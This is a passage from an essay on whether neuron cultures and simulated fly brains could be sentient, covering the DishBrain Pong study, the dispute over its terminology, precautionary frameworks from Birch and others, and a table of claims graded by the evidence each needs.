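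The team expected the cells to learn because of the *free energy principle*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. According to the theory, self-organising systems tend to avoid surprising input. If missing the ball leads to unpredictable stimulation, the cells should change their activity to miss less often.

In 399 sessions, the team compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. Rallies got longer when mouse or human neurons controlled the paddle. They did not get longer with chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, or a program that moved the paddle at random. In the first five minutes, the human neurons performed worse than the empty chips.

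A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what followed a miss. Rallies grew longer over time only when unpredictable stimulation followed a miss. When the ball kept bouncing after a miss, the cells still received its position but did not improve. When silence and a restart followed a miss, the cells did somewhat better than when the ball kept bouncing, but they did not improve significantly during a session.

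These are good grounds for saying that the cells adapted to feedback within a session. But the learning was limited, because the cultures seemed to start again each day. Kagan and colleagues also note that the stimulation differed between conditions. Scientific American explained that the cells received electrical signals rather than seeing a game, and that the researchers turned the signals and responses into a picture of Pong. The NESS (2022), a blog, argued that the researchers could have drawn the same exchange as hundreds of other things.

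Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, a culture that learns from stimulation is sentient, and so is Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly once it has a learning rule. Neither experiment tested for sentience in the sense used here, because neither could show whether anything felt good or bad. The cells came to avoid the unpredictable stimulation, but a system can avoid something without disliking it. Many more people saw the word "sentience" in the paper's title than saw the definition in its introduction.

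Other researchers objected in the same journal. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) called the negative reaction among scientists legitimate and questioned the claim that the cells displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Two researchers wrote the letter and 28 others signed it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had already described the results as interesting but simple circuit responses. That is a fair description of what the team measured, but it is not enough to show that the cells felt nothing, since human brains also consist of circuits that respond.

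Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". They explained that the word has a technical sense in their field, as do "surprise", which is a quantity of information, and "beliefs", which are probability distributions. They denied seeking publicity and pointed out that they had added a clear definition during peer review. But they agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate, and proposed that papers include glossaries and that researchers agree on standard terms.

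Their defence answers the charge that they had no definition, but not the complaint about the title, because people who read only the headline don't see the definition. The Ethics Blog of Uppsala University's bioethics centre similarly observed that the team had not meant what attracted attention. Replacing "sentience" with its definition is a simple precaution, and "Neurons in a dish adapt to stimulation" would have been accurate and caused less alarm. The alternative "thinking system", which the Uehiro blog's *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics* discusses, would only have moved the argument to another loaded term. A later study with the same system, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, uses the phrase "simple biological intelligence".

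### Taking care without making a claim

A system can warrant careful treatment even when there are no good grounds for calling it conscious. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed that she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube or the painful suctioning of her airway. When she could communicate again, she described how frightened she had been. Her carers could have explained the tube with almost no effort, even though nobody could have shown at the time that she was conscious.

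Bainbridge was a human with a damaged brain, so the chance that she was conscious was never remote. For less familiar cases, Birch proposes the category of a *sentience candidate*. A system qualifies if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. A system that falls short is an *investigation priority* if further research could plausibly show that it is a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions.

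Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, and insect larvae and nematode worms as investigation priorities. A simulated insect doesn't automatically have the same status as the insect it models. Present fly models have particular trouble meeting the second condition, because nobody knows which of their states, if any, would be bad for them, so nobody can design precautions. An invented probability of one in 95 can't replace evidence about those states. Hunger, its own reward signals and good results in the trade-off test would greatly strengthen the case for making a fly model an investigation priority.

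Anders Sandberg, whom Eon Systems lists among its advisers, proposed a simpler rule in his 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*, that researchers should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. The rule is easy to apply because it requires no theory of consciousness. It would change little for flies, because laboratories already breed and kill living flies in enormous numbers. It would matter a great deal for the mouse brain that Eon plans to emulate, since laboratory mice have legal protection in many countries. The rule is less clear about models that fall well short of emulation, such as Eon's fly, and applying it to every program named after an animal would be excessive.

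Under Bradley and Saad's low threshold, a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. Their main example is Emma, an imagined human brain emulation whose makers test her in secret and alter her goals. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems, and that developers should delay until they have resolved the ethical problems. Their argument is most persuasive for emulations of people. For a fly model, people would mostly disagree about whether a probability of one in 95, or one in 10,000, is negligible.

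Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas addressed research organisations in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). They offer five principles:

1. Research should aim to understand and assess consciousness in AI, so as to prevent the mistreatment of conscious systems.
2. Organisations should develop conscious systems only if doing so would contribute significantly to those aims, and only with effective safeguards against suffering.
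3. They should proceed in phases, with expert advice and strict attention to risk.
4. They should share what they learn, except where it would help irresponsible people to create systems that could suffer.
5. They should avoid overconfident public statements and acknowledge how uncertain the subject is.

The fifth principle would have applied to both sides in September. The second principle is harder to apply to a fly model, because people who build one to play a video game are not trying to make it conscious and may not think the principle applies to them.

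### Whether precaution wastes concern

Critics of precaution argue that concern for programs that don't feel leaves less for beings that do. Chandaria and colleagues write that people who wrongly attribute consciousness to AI systems might, for example, divert resources from humans and animals, or restrict the monitoring and testing that keep those systems safe. By the judge's figures, a living fly is about 28 times as likely to be conscious as a simulated one, so someone with an hour to spend on the welfare of flies should probably spend it on living ones.

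Large numbers of simulations can increase the waste. Webb links to a list of hundreds of projects with simulated flies. If 10,000 copies of the judge's model were running, the expected number of conscious flies would be 105. Because the copies are alike, though, probably either all of them are conscious or none are, and there is still about a 99 per cent chance that none are. A campaign to protect them would most likely help nobody. But if they are conscious, all 10,000 might suffer at once. Chandaria and colleagues mention the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's fear that easy copying could cause an explosion of artificial suffering.

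Birch answers the objection by requiring precautions to be proportionate. He suggests that panels of citizens judge whether each measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than is reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. A ban on simulated flies would fail the consistency test in a society that allows fly spray. Asking hobbyists not to stimulate a model's harm-sensing neurons merely for entertainment might pass, because it would burden them so little. But even a light measure must be adequate to the risk, and it may protect nothing if it rests on a guess about what the neurons do.

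The objection therefore counts strongly against burdensome measures for present models, but only weakly against modest preparation for later ones. Birch's *run-ahead principle* holds that regulation should stay ahead of the risks from current technology and allow for credible future developments. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within the next several years. Such forecasts are often too optimistic, but rules also take years to write.

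Birch would require companies to hold a licence if their work creates even a small risk of producing artificial sentience candidates, and to sign a code of practice that includes norms of transparency. This would probably cover a company trying to emulate a mouse, but it would miss most of the people who alarmed the public in September, since they were individuals working with a free file and an AI coding tool. Connectome distributors would reach more of them by publishing a code of practice alongside their data.

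### A scale of statements

People often argue about whether a model "is conscious" when the evidence could support only a much weaker claim. The table lists statements about a simulated fly, both claims and denials, from modest to strong. Stronger statements require much more support. If the only available argument is the one based on the living fly, "probably conscious" requires an average probability of about 0.8 for each of the three claims, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is just over a half.

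| Statement | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The program uses a fly's wiring." | Published code and a named wiring map | Whether the wiring affects what the fly does |
| "The fly's wiring produces this behaviour." | The behaviour fails with scrambled wiring, while the senses, body and training stay the same | Whether the behaviour has anything to do with consciousness |
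| "The model shows a marker of consciousness." | The marker has the same kind of cause as in living animals, and nobody built or trained the model to show it | Whether the marker is reliable outside living animals |
| "According to this theory, the model is conscious." | An independent check that the model, or its hardware, meets every condition of the named theory | Whether the theory is true |
| "There is a realistic possibility that the model is conscious." | Support from a credible theory, and markers that survive tests of rival explanations | How likely it is, and whether the model can suffer |
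| "The model is probably conscious." | Strong grounds for all three claims, or for a theory that the model satisfies in its own right | What its experience is like |
| "The model is conscious." | All of the above, independent replication, and a theory that has succeeded on people and animals and has good grounds for extending to machines | What its experience is like |
| "Nobody has shown that the model is conscious." | A fair review of the claims and the tests | Whether it is conscious |
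| "The model is very unlikely to be conscious." | Reasons to doubt both the copy and the network's own organisation | A small chance, which the speaker should estimate |
| "The model is not conscious." | An argument that rules out the copy, the network's own organisation and the hardware | Nothing, if the argument is sound |
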